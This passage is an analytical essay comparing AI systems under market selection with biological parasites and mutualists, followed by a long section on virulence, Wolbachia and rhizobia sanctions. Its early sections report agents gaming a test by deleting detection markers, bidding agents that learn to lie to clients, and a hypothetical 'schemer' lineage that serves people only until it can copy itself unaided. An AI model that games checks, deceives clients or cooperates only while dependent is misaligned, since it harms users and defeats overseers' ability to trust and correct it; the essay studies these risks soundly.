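The role of selection matters more for the comparison with parasites than the speeds do. In the Darwinian case, the better lineage has to grow from 1 in 10,000 to about 90 percent of the population before the loss falls to 1 percent. In the Lamarckian case, the model's equations imply that it has typically grown only to about 1.5 in 10,000 by that point, because the others soon behave almost as well. Selection still operates, but it accounts for almost none of the fall in loss. This also weakens the third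 premise, because selection contributes little to the spread of any trait that systems or their developers can recognise as useful and adopt for themselves.

So far the model assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best, but Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The searching lineage then approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more variants only get it there sooner. Its scores keep improving as it does so. Selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage with the best behaviour still leaves more offspring, but a small error takes a long time to correct. If the best behaviour is 0.60 and the evaluator aims for 0.55, the better lineage needs about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population.

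Lo and Zhao present this as a warning about flawed tests, with selection as a slow safeguard. However, "best" in their model means only whatever makes a lineage grow. Suppose developers aim for what is good for users, but the market rewards something slightly different. By the same theorem, systems built to the developers' specification gradually lose ground to systems that suit the market. If prompts were revised weekly, 1,800 generations would take about 35 years, which gives developers time to notice. If the difference were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the change would take a little over two years.

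### Displaying what gets copied

An AI system that can plan can work out what people look for when they decide which systems to keep, and supply it. Owl-like eyes on a moth's wings took many generations of selection to evolve, whereas an AI system could adjust what it shows a new customer on the first day.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies this idea to training. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behaviour it produces. The essay's rule of thumb is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". For example, if patterns usually gain influence when developers praise the model, a pattern that seeks praise will usually gain influence. The same reasoning applies after release,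 since an agent that tries to keep customers subscribed will tend to keep them.

Selecting agents that appear to do well improves quality only to the extent that appearance and quality are correlated. Foresight weakens that correlation, because an agent that foresees the effect of reporting success can do so whether or not it succeeded, while an agent without foresight may report success mainly when it has succeeded. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one of the self-rewriting agents got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

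*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions after competing for a contract. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders have private profiles of their real abilities, costs and schedules. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who sees the profiles and records false claims. After one session, an agent reviews both bidders' statements and the outcome, and rewrites its instructions. The table gives the results for agents whose original instructions did not mention deception.

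| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing deception, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

Every model made at least one false claim in 84 percent or more of its sessions even before it revised its instructions. The agents' reflections suggest that the deception was often deliberate, since Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent.

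The experiment by Ying and colleagues does not establish that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as they call it. Biologists use that term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Each agent revised its instructions once and left no copies, and nobody tested whether a few honest bidders could prosper among many dishonest ones. It is also unclear how many of the extra contracts the agents won because they lied more, since an agent that has studied a rival's bid may simply have learned to write a better one.

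The results for honesty are harder to interpret. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise towards honesty, Gemini won every contract and used deception in only about 40 percent of its turns. But it made more than five false claims per session, compared with under four after unguided revision. Strategies learned under the opposite instruction, to deceive, transferred better to nine scenarios that the agents had not seen. Gemini and Qwen won every time with them, while Qwen won about two thirds of the time with the supposedly honest strategy.

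In the Price equation, an agent's revision of its own instructions is part of transmission. Selection could then favour the same revisions, if clients rehired the winning agents or other firms copied their instructions. In that case, planning would speed up a change that selection favoured anyway.

### Acting as no ancestor has acted

The liver fluke's manipulation of ants has worked for many generations, but a planner can produce behaviour that has never been tried, by working out that it would serve some purpose in new circumstances.

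Imagine two lineages of AI systems, A and B, that depend on people for electricity, repairs and copying. Both serve people equally well. Members of A would go on doing so whatever happened, but members of B serve people because they calculate that this keeps them running. If B could ever maintain and copy itself without help, it would stop. Let *z* be 1 for systems with B's disposition and 0 for the others. As long as both lineages need people, they behave identically, so they leave the same number of copies on average, and the selection term for the disposition is

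Cov(w, z)/w̄ = 0

This holds in every generation before self-sufficiency. If B starts with 30 percent of the population, its expected share after a hundred generations is still 30 percent. Stronger competition doesn't change that expected share, because both lineages respond to it in the same way. Selection might turn both into excellent mutualists without making B's disposition rarer or more common. Once B became self-sufficient, the covariance could become large, but by then people would no longer control B's copying.

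The disposition's frequency would therefore depend on how training produces it, on redesign, and on luck. Luck matters most when there are few lineages. If one of five equally large model families has the disposition, and chance alone decides which family eventually replaces the others, the disposition has a one in five chance of becoming universal. An unused disposition is also less likely to decay in AI systems than in organisms, because exact copying preserves it indefinitely, whereas random mutation gradually degrades biological traits that selection no longer maintains.

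An exact zero is an idealisation, and small departures from it can matter. Suppose developers stage situations in which a system seems to have become self-sufficient, and use them to catch and discard 1 percent of B's members each generation. Starting from half the population, B would fall to about 27 percent after 100 generations and below 1 percent after 500. That might be enough to curb B among prompts that people revise every week. Among frontier models with a new generation every six months, five years of testing would reduce B's share only from 50 to about 47 percent.

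The tests would also have to fool B into concluding that it no longer needs people, because actually making it independent of them would create the situation the tests are supposed to prevent. The covariance could be positive, too. If B's disposition tends to come with skill at long-range planning, and customers pay for that skill, the disposition will spread as a correlated trait.

*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that can all produce the behaviour that training rewards most. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. "Schemers" have a different long-term goal and seek selection to gain the power to achieve it. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward in training. Lineage B is a schemer. A fitness-seeker might keep following whatever selection pressure it was under, and a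 kludge might continue much as before or do something strange. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that very similar behaviour in training can therefore lead to radically different results after release.

Behaviour during training does not distinguish these motives, so the dispute is about which of them training is likely to produce. One argument for expecting schemers is that power helps with almost any long-term goal, and a great many such goals are possible. A commenter on the original essay objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless one also knows which kinds of motive neural networks tend to learn. A lineage's success in the market cannot settle this dispute.

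Lineage A is not entirely safe either, because its loyalty might change after release without any change in its weights. Other readers objected that the original essay had ignored reflection, in which a system thinks about its own aims and revises them. The follow-up accepts that reflection may turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want, and predicts that systems with better memory and communication will influence one another's aims after release.

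### Agreeing to stop competing

Unlike flukes, planners might negotiate limits on copying, or a ban on some profitable but harmful practice, and this could end selection instead of redirecting it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what that would take. It calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

The spread of farming is one of Assadi's examples. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Most hunter-gatherers would probably not have chosen this outcome, but they had no way to coordinate against it.

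Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent such a future:

- a world government that can ban practices which bring a competitive advantage but which nobody wants
- strong coordination among many independent powers
- a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its competitors and still survive

Assadi finds it hard to see how to avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three. If that is right, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the absence of all three. For example, if the first has an even chance of being absent, and each of the others has an even chance of being absent when the earlier ones are, the probability is at least one in eight. It could be higher, because an evolutionary future could still happen with some or all of them present.

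Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi discusses two reasons coordination can fail even if everyone is rational. One is private information. To bargain, each side needs to know how strong the other is, but a country that proved its nuclear forces could survive an attack might reveal how to destroy them. The other is that binding commitments are hard to make. Suppose two states agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 to avoid one. The first state can then use its larger share to grow stronger and demand more.

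Technology could help enforce treaties. The parties might deposit money that they would lose by breaking the treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it, but they would have to trust the machines. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote nuclear inspection software designed to cheat while looking innocent to expert reviewers. The winning program could approve an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

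Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code, or by modifying themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code only about as well as we understand our brains. The same technology might instead help people preserve their own choices. AI systems do not age, and if one's goals drifted, people could restore it to an earlier state.

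If deployed AI systems agreed to limit copying, a system that broke the agreement would leave more copies than those that kept it. Selection would therefore favour breaking the agreement unless the parties could detect and stop such systems. Even an agreement that held might be bad for people, as when agents representing rival sellers agree to keep prices high.

Agents might also learn to cooperate without any formal agreement. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with three language models. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give any amount to the other, which received double that amount. Giving left the donor poorer, but everyone could get richer if everyone gave. Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could benefit from being generous only through reputation.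 A donor learned what the recipient had given in the previous round, and got similar information about up to two other agents, the recipient's previous partner and that partner's own previous partner.

After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each model.

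Cooperation increased in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two, so a small initial difference may have decided the result. With GPT-4o, agents became poorer over the generations in all five runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

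In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised the earnings of Claude's agents, though they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may not explain these differences. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have been moving towards its own default behaviour, which biologists would call a mutation bias. The donor game had no neutral condition to rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues later raised the same problem.

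A theorem in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows that a strong enough bias of this kind in players' random changes of strategy can by itself make them cooperate more than half the time, even when the payoffs favour selfishness. *Not a Monolith* (2026) cites work that found a cooperative bias in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in a different test, and later work that found it in several Western models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4o's poor record in the donor game therefore may not reflect a general unwillingness to cooperate.

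Cooperation that comes from a model's habits lasts only if developers keep building models with those habits. If selfish variants earn more, selection works against the habits, and they survive only if developers' efforts to keep them are stronger than that selection. Planners that cooperate out of habit have therefore not ended competition the way an enforceable agreement would.

### The dispute over biological agency

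Biologists disagree about whether even ordinary organisms are active enough to require changes to the theory of natural selection. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that "agency" could fill gaps left by gene-centred explanations. They meant an organism's capacity to maintain itself by regulating its own structure and activity as conditions change, not conscious intentions.

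James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in *Biological agency* that agency was a concept without a research programme. They rejected the claim that neither physical mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain agency. Svensson (2026) agrees in *Agency in evolutionary biology* and calls the concept redundant. On this view, an animal searches for food or regulates its temperature because past selection produced animals that do, and calling this agency adds nothing to the explanation. Ball objects in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target.

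The two sides disagree less about selection itself than this exchange suggests. *Is Life Just Different?* (Ball, Quanta Magazine, 2026) points out that conventional theory already allows for an organism's choices to influence selection. If animals start eating a new plant, perhaps by learning from one another, selection may begin to favour those best able to digest it. Biologists call this behavioural drive. In the related Baldwin effect, selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. Agents could affect selection in a similar way. If an agent persuaded its company to judge agents by customer satisfaction instead of by audits, the company would then favour agents that please customers, including agents that had nothing to do with the change.

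Svensson's argument transfers poorly to AI, however. Evolutionary theory explains an animal's behaviour by the same process that produced its goals. A language model gets most of its abilities from human writing and further training, before any customer uses it. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, because what people have learned becomes part of the model from the start. Selection among deployed systems then acts on goals that it did not create. DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine that the idea of organisms devising their own goals is untestable except in beings that can report on their own mental states. Language models do produce such reports, though whether they are accurate is a separate question.

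### What carries over to planners

A biological finding that depends only on which behaviour leaves more copies should still hold when individuals can plan. If hosts drop partners that visibly give nothing back, helpful partners should become more common whether they help from habit or by calculation. Planners may become helpful sooner, because a system that sees others lose their customers can change its behaviour before it loses its own. But a planner can also learn to look helpful, so the outcome depends on how well the host can see what its partner does.

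The same goes for findings about competition that leaves everyone worse off. Each agent may foresee that exploiting people will eventually ruin the business for all of them, but foresight will not prevent this if an agent that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't and they cannot make an enforceable agreement. The selfishly instructed models that spread through Willis and colleagues' games could write strategies in advance, and their groups still did badly.

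Biology is a much worse guide to how quickly AI systems adapt. A parasite may need many generations to adapt to a new host, while an AI system might do so within a single conversation. If a lineage of AI systems has never shown a behaviour, that is also weaker evidence that it can't than it would be for organisms. If no fluke has ever manipulated a certain animal, flukes probably lack the means, but an AI system that can plan may not have had a reason yet.

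Long records of cooperation lose the most value as evidence. The algae inside a coral cannot be waiting for a chance to live without it, but an AI lineage could serve people for a hundred generations and still contain systems that would stop as soon as they could manage alone. Boudry's reassurance that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts has the same weakness, because those parasites still needed hosts. If AI systems can plan, their record of cooperation is good evidence of their future behavior only while they still need people and know that they do.

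## What biologists have found about parasites and mutualists

Biologists once expected parasites to eventually become harmless, because a parasite that kills its host destroys its own habitat. According to *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, researchers challenged this view in the mid-twentieth century, when they began to consider how strains of the same parasite compete. Harming hosts less might benefit the species as a whole, but a slightly more harmful strain will replace a milder one if it infects twice as many new hosts.

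### How much harm pays

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, and biologists often measure it as the added death rate. The standard theory of how it evolves, due to Roy Anderson and Robert May, scores each strain by its basic reproduction number, R₀. This is the number of new infections that one infected host causes when all the other hosts are susceptible:

R₀ = β(α)N / (μ + α + γ)

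Here α is virulence, μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, γ is the rate at which they recover, N is the density of susceptible hosts, and β is the transmission rate, which may depend on virulence. As *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains, the formula multiplies the rate at which an infected host causes new infections by the average length of an infection.

If these quantities could evolve independently, a parasite would evolve to be harmless, long-lasting and extremely contagious. Most models therefore assume a trade-off. A parasite has to multiply inside its host to be contagious, and *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* describes some damage from this as inevitable.

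Suppose that transmission grows as the square root of virulence, so that β = k√α for some constant k. An infection that is four times as deadly is then only twice as contagious, and

R₀ = kN√α / (μ + γ + α)

This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when μ + γ + α = 2α, so the best virulence is α = μ + γ. At that virulence, half of all infections end in death from the disease. If μ + γ is 0.05 per day, for example, a harmless infection would last 20 days on average, and one with the best virulence would last 10. A strain four times as virulent as the best would spread twice as fast but last only 4 days, so it would cause 20 percent fewer infections. A strain a quarter as virulent would last 16 days but spread half as fast, so it would also cause 20 percent fewer.

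If transmission grows in proportion to virulence instead, R₀ equals kN × α/(μ + γ + α). The fraction is 0.5 when α equals μ + γ, 0.9 when α is nine times as large, and 0.99 when it is 99 times as large. Further increases in virulence raise R₀ by less and less, but they always raise it, so selection keeps making the parasite deadlier. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* therefore calls the shape of the relationship between transmission and virulence critical.

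Many curves lie between these two. If β is proportional to α raised to a power c between 0 and 1, the best virulence is c(μ + γ)/(1 − c), and the disease kills the host in a share c of infections. The theory's best-known prediction, "intermediate" virulence, could therefore mean killing one infected host in ten or nine in ten.

The strain with the highest R₀ also wins only in the long run. Early in an epidemic, when hosts are plentiful, the strain whose infections multiply fastest per day outpaces the others. In the square-root example, if the highest R₀ of any strain is 4, the strain that grows fastest at the start has an R₀ of only 1.9 and is sixteen times as deadly as the strain with the highest R₀. The faster-growing strain's share of infections falls later, as susceptible hosts run out.

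### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

The classic test of the theory began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to kill European rabbits, which were pests there. The virus causes little more than a skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but the strain Australia used killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Over the following decades, Frank Fenner and colleagues collected virus from the wild and tested it on laboratory rabbits, so they could track changes in the virus even though the wild rabbits were changing too.

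Within two years, milder strains of myxoma virus had taken over, even though people kept releasing deadly ones. The milder strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* gives a range of 70 to 95 percent for most of the strains that replaced the original. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, and they have more time to do so when the rabbit survives longer. Rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, which kept the virus from becoming milder still, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains. A different strain released in France followed much the same course across Europe.

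The trade-off in rabbits therefore differed slightly from the one in the square-root example. According to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, researchers first described it as a trade-off between virulence and recovery. Deadlier strains had less time to spread from rabbits that died, but more time to spread from survivors, which recovered more slowly. In the formula, γ falls as α rises. If γ = g/α for some constant g, and transmission stays the same, R₀ is largest when α + g/α is smallest, which happens at α = √g. Selection can thus favor intermediate virulence even when deadlier strains are no more contagious from day to day. Researchers later found evidence of a trade-off with the transmission rate as well.

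The rabbits then evolved resistance. This probably selected for a deadlier virus, because a strain deadly enough to outlast an ordinary rabbit's immune system might not outlast a resistant rabbit's. Viruses collected in Australia between 2012 and 2015 could all kill laboratory rabbits quickly. In these quick deaths, bacteria invaded the internal organs and the rabbits showed few of the usual signs of myxomatosis. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* suggests that selection favoured viruses that provoke less inflammation in the skin, because they can multiply there for longer and spread more easily.

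It is less certain how far the theory applies beyond rabbits. *The three Ts* lists studies in which virulence and transmission rise together, in malaria, in HIV, and in parasites of water fleas and monarch butterflies. These studies support a trade-off but don't establish its shape. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* objects that models usually assume transmission levels off as virulence rises, though few studies have checked. Without knowing the shape of the trade-off, biologists can't predict where a parasite's virulence will settle.

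The theory also assumes that a host's death reduces the parasite's spread. If hosts usually die after they have passed the infection on, selection only weakly favors parasites that keep them alive. Some damage may not help the parasite spread at all, and the trade-off wouldn't explain that damage.

### Passing from parent to offspring

Parasites and mutualists can spread vertically, from a host to its offspring, or horizontally, between unrelated hosts. A parasite that spreads only vertically depends on its host having offspring. Suppose infected hosts have 10 percent fewer offspring than uninfected ones, and all of those offspring inherit the infection. After 50 generations, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts will have fallen to about half a percent of its starting value.

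Horizontal transmission relaxes this limit. Let F be the number of offspring an infected host has relative to an uninfected one, ℓ the share of them that escape infection, and h the number of unrelated hosts it infects per generation. A rare infection spreads if

F(1 − ℓ) + h > 1

If every offspring of an infected host inherits the parasite, a parasite that reduces its host's number of offspring by 30 percent can spread as long as each infected host also infects, on average, more than 0.3 unrelated hosts. A harmless parasite can persist through inheritance alone, and one that helps its host can spread that way.

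Fig wasps in Panama provide a natural comparison. Female wasps enter a fig, pollinate its flowers, lay their eggs and die inside. Tiny worms called nematodes arrive on the wasps, eat them and lay eggs. The young worms then climb onto the young female wasps leaving for new figs. If only one mother wasp entered the fig, the worms can infect only her daughters, but if several entered, worms from one wasp can also infect the others' daughters.

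Fig wasp mothers die inside the fig and stay there, so biologists can count them. When a fig holds only one mother, biologists can also count her offspring and check for parasitic worms. A comparison of eleven wasp species, covering 1,444 single-mother broods, found that worms were more harmful in species whose females more often shared figs. In the two species that shared least, 99 percent of broods had a single mother, and infected wasps had 101 and 97 percent as many offspring as uninfected ones. In the two that shared most, 31 and 24 percent of broods had a single mother, and infected wasps had 84 and 89 percent as many offspring.

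Most other members of these worms' group only ride on insects, so the worms have probably become more harmful over their history. But eleven species are a small sample, and the wasps may differ in other ways that affect the worms. Bashey (2007) found that comparisons of this kind largely supported the theory, while experiments gave mixed results.

Experiments can change the route of transmission while keeping the species the same. In 1991 Bull, Molineux and Rice forced phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to pass only from a bacterium to its descendants. The phages became less virulent and lost the ability to infect new cells, according to *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation*. In a related experiment, a shared route of transmission turned two competing parasites, the phages f1 and IKe, into partners. In each of fifty rounds, they infected bacteria together, passed jointly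 to the bacteria's descendants, and then infected new cells. They evolved to pack their genetic material into a single particle, and one of them could no longer infect cells without the other, according to the dissertation *The evolution of cooperation and conflict, experimental model systems and theory*.

Sachs and Wilcox (2006) studied a mutualistic alga that lives inside the upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea*. According to a project summary on Grantome, they made some of the algae pass between unrelated jellyfish and others pass from parent to offspring. The algae that passed between unrelated jellyfish multiplied faster inside their hosts, and those hosts grew and reproduced less. Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, found a similar change in bacteria that live inside amoebae. When the bacteria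 had to reach new hosts to survive, they became more infectious and more virulent, largely through changes in which genes were active.

### A parasite that became helpful

In California, *Wolbachia* bacteria went from harming fruit flies to helping them in less than twenty years. *Wolbachia* live inside insect cells and pass from mother to offspring. Starting in the 1980s, they spread more than 700 kilometres north through populations of the fly *Drosophila simulans* within a decade, even though infected females laid 15 to 20 percent fewer eggs in the laboratory.

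By the reasoning above, a parasite that passes from parent to offspring and does this much harm should have died out. It spread because most of an uninfected female's embryos die if she mates with a young infected male, while infection protects a female's eggs from this effect. Once the infection was common, being uninfected reduced a female's fitness more than being infected did.

For *From Parasite to Mutualist* (2007), Weeks, Turelli and colleagues caught flies in 2002 and 2004, used an antibiotic to cure some of the flies in each family line, and counted eggs. In older data, infected females laid 19.4 percent fewer eggs than uninfected ones. In the 2004 flies, infected females laid 10.4 percent more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 18.2 percent. A line of infected flies kept in the laboratory since 1988 still had the earlier deficit in egg-laying.

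Either the flies or the bacteria could have changed, so Weeks and colleagues bred the 1988 bacteria into flies with the genetic background of a 2004 line, and the 2004 bacteria into flies with the background of a 1988 line. The number of eggs the flies laid depended on which bacteria they carried, and the flies' own genes made no detectable difference. The old and new bacteria were compatible with each other and identical in the stretches of DNA the team examined, so a different strain had probably not invaded.

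Once nearly all the flies were infected, killing embryos did not help one *Wolbachia* variant outcompete another, because all of them protected eggs equally well. A variant could gain only by increasing F(1 − ℓ), in practice mainly by helping its host lay more eggs. Weeks and colleagues estimated the helpful variants' advantage at about 5 percent per generation. Over the roughly 200 generations between 1988 and 2002, that advantage would take a variant from one in 10,000 to about 63 percent of the infected population. With a 1 percent advantage, it would have reached less than 0.1 percent.

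Evidence from wild flies is weaker. Weeks and colleagues had no new egg counts from females caught in the wild. In earlier counts, infected females produced 8 percent fewer eggs than uninfected ones in 1988–89 and 3 percent more in 1992–93, but the difference between the two periods was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Vertical transmission had also selected only for benefits to the flies that carried the bacteria. When young infected males mated with uninfected females, 92 percent of the eggs still died.

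Selection on hosts can also change their symbionts, the organisms that live in or on them. In *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution*, Faria, Martins and colleagues (2016) bred flies of another species to survive infection with a virus. *Wolbachia* variants differ in how well they protect flies from viruses, and particular variants completely replaced the others in the selected flies.

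### Strains that share a host

Horizontal transmission may not be the only reason worms are more harmful in figs with several mother wasps, because those figs also bring together worms from different families. When unrelated strains share a host, a strain that exploits it less gets a smaller share of the host's resources, and its competitors harm the host anyway. Frank's *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence* therefore links virulence to how closely related the strains in a host are.

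The idea fits into a very small model. Suppose a strain exploits its host with intensity g, between 0 and 1, while the average intensity in that host is G. More exploitation leaves the host with less to give, so the total available is 1 − G, and the strain's share of it is g/G. Its success is

(g/G) × (1 − G)

The relatedness of the strains in a host, r, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than strains picked at random. When strains exploit the host at a fraction 1 − r of the maximum intensity, no rare strain that exploits it more or less can outcompete them. If r is 0.75, that fraction is a quarter. If r is 0, the strains exploit the host at full intensity and destroy it, although all of them would do better if all held back.

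*Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* concludes from models that the route of transmission matters mainly because it affects how closely related the symbionts in a host are. Vertical transmission tends to fill a host with close relatives, but so does any process in which only a few cells start each infection. A horizontally transmitted symbiont could therefore be very cooperative if a single cell started each infection.

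*The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* presents models in which horizontal transmission can strengthen selection for helpfulness and vertical transmission often weakens it. This can happen when hosts prefer helpful partners, because a helpful symbiont then gains more hosts, and this advantage grows with its chances to find new ones. The models leave out competition between symbionts inside a host, which could weaken the effect.

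A parasite that transmits poorly can still be virulent. In one experiment with bacteria and viruses, scarce hosts and, to a lesser extent, unrelated competitors favoured viruses that killed faster, even though these viruses transmitted less well. Competition inside the host outweighed the benefit of reaching new hosts.

### Partner choice and sanctions

Soybeans and other legumes depend on rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in small swellings (nodules) on the plant's roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Rhizobia lack vertical transmission: each plant picks them up from the soil, usually from several strains that are often unrelated. Converting nitrogen, called fixing it, uses energy that a bacterium could put into reproducing, so strains that take the food and fix nothing should spread.

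A host could prevent this by accepting only helpful partners (partner choice) or by cutting support to partners that do not help (sanctions). Legumes cannot reliably keep unhelpful rhizobia out, so they would need sanctions.

In 2003, researchers tested for sanctions by making normally helpful rhizobia stop fixing nitrogen. They replaced the air around soybean roots with a mix of argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which reduced fixation to about 1 percent of normal without changing the bacteria's genes. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules, and gave the controls ordinary air.

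Rhizobia that were unable to fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. In the single-nodule tests, oxygen levels inside their nodules fell within 48 hours, apparently because the plant restricted the supply. The bacteria's own lack of nitrogen probably doesn't explain their lower reproduction, because even at 1 percent of the normal rate, they would have fixed enough to quadruple their numbers during the ten-day single-nodule test.

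A plant doesn't have to catch every cheat. Suppose that cheats under sanctions leave half as many descendants as helpful rhizobia, as in the experiment, while those that escape leave 20 percent more than helpful ones. If the plant catches a share q of cheats, their average success relative to helpful rhizobia is

0.5q + 1.2(1 − q)

This falls below 1 when q exceeds about 29 percent. If escaping doubled a cheat's success, the plant would have to catch two thirds of the cheats.

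Cheats could escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with helpful rhizobia, because the plant controls oxygen for the whole nodule. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that soybeans impose only partial sanctions when fixation is intermediate, as it would be in a mixed nodule. It also reports that rhizobia that interfere with the plant's signaling by the hormone ethylene accumulated more resources. These rhizobia succeeded partly by manipulating the host's response instead of by fixing nitrogen.

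*Managing Friends and Foes* describes a trade-off between sanctioning poor partners in mixed nodules and defending against enemies. Rhizobia also have the advantage of reproducing faster than their hosts. They can divide every few hours, while legumes usually have one generation a year, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*. Even so, *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, can suppress cheats by shutting down the nodule's normal functions and activating its defences. Unhelpful strains remain common in some soils, according to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, so sanctions limit cheating but don't eliminate it.

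### How often mutualists turn into parasites

*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that mutualisms are abundant and widespread, even though in theory they are always likely to break down. The usual reasoning is that each partner gains immediately by giving less.

Partners can stop helping by exploiting the host, which makes them parasites, or by leaving it, which only deprives the host of a helper. Leaving seems to be common among bacteria that hosts pick up from their surroundings. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum*, a paper on the soybean's bacterial partner, explains that bacteria that adapt to life in the soil may lose their ability to live with a host.

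To find out what happened over longer periods, biologists compare related species and infer what their ancestors were like. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011), Sachs, Skophammer and Regus did this for bacteria that live with animals, plants and other complex organisms, and found that mutualism had both arisen and broken down many times. In 2014, Sachs and other colleagues used a family tree of the Proteobacteria, a very large group of bacteria, to infer 34 to 39 separate origins of mutualism, more often from parasites than from free-living ancestors. They inferred few changes back to parasitism.

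In *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017), the ecologist Megan Frederickson argued that experimenters can easily get mutualists to give each other less, but that few mutualisms are known to have collapsed in nature.

Family trees could miss some collapses, however. A mutualist that turned into a parasite and soon died out, perhaps along with its hosts, would leave no living descendants to compare. Trees of species also leave out cheating strains within a species, such as those among rhizobia. There is good evidence that mutualist lineages rarely become lasting lineages of parasites, but less evidence about how often individual strains start to exploit their hosts.

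A small genetic change can turn a mutualist into a parasite. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, studied a variant of *Wolbachia* that multiplies to high numbers in fruit flies and shortens their lives. They traced its virulence to extra copies of a region containing eight genes. The more copies the bacteria carried, the more they multiplied and the more harm they did. This variant passes from mother to offspring, so vertical transmission does not prevent harmful variants from arising. It only selects against them once they exist, and that selection can be weak because a fly that dies early may already have laid most of its eggs.

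A partner can also change from helpful to harmful without evolving. *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis* (Kamal, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the relationship between a single-celled organism and the algae inside it changes in this way depending on the environment. Other partners fit neither label well. *Mutualism in disguise* describes a mosquito parasite that spreads both vertically and horizontally and promotes the development of its host's eggs, through which it can reach the next generation.

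### When parasites drive hosts extinct

Most parasites do not wipe out their hosts, because hosts become too scarce to sustain the infection while some are still alive. R₀ is proportional to the host population size, N, so it falls as the population shrinks, and the infection declines once N is below (μ + α + γ)/β. This happens even if the parasite has not evolved to harm its hosts less.

A parasite can drive a host species extinct if another host, called a reservoir, keeps the parasite circulating. Mosquitoes spread avian malaria among Hawaii's native honeycreepers, and other birds can carry the disease without dying out, so honeycreepers remain at risk even as they become rare. If such a disease shrank a population of 1,000 by 10 percent a year, only one bird would be left after about 70 years.

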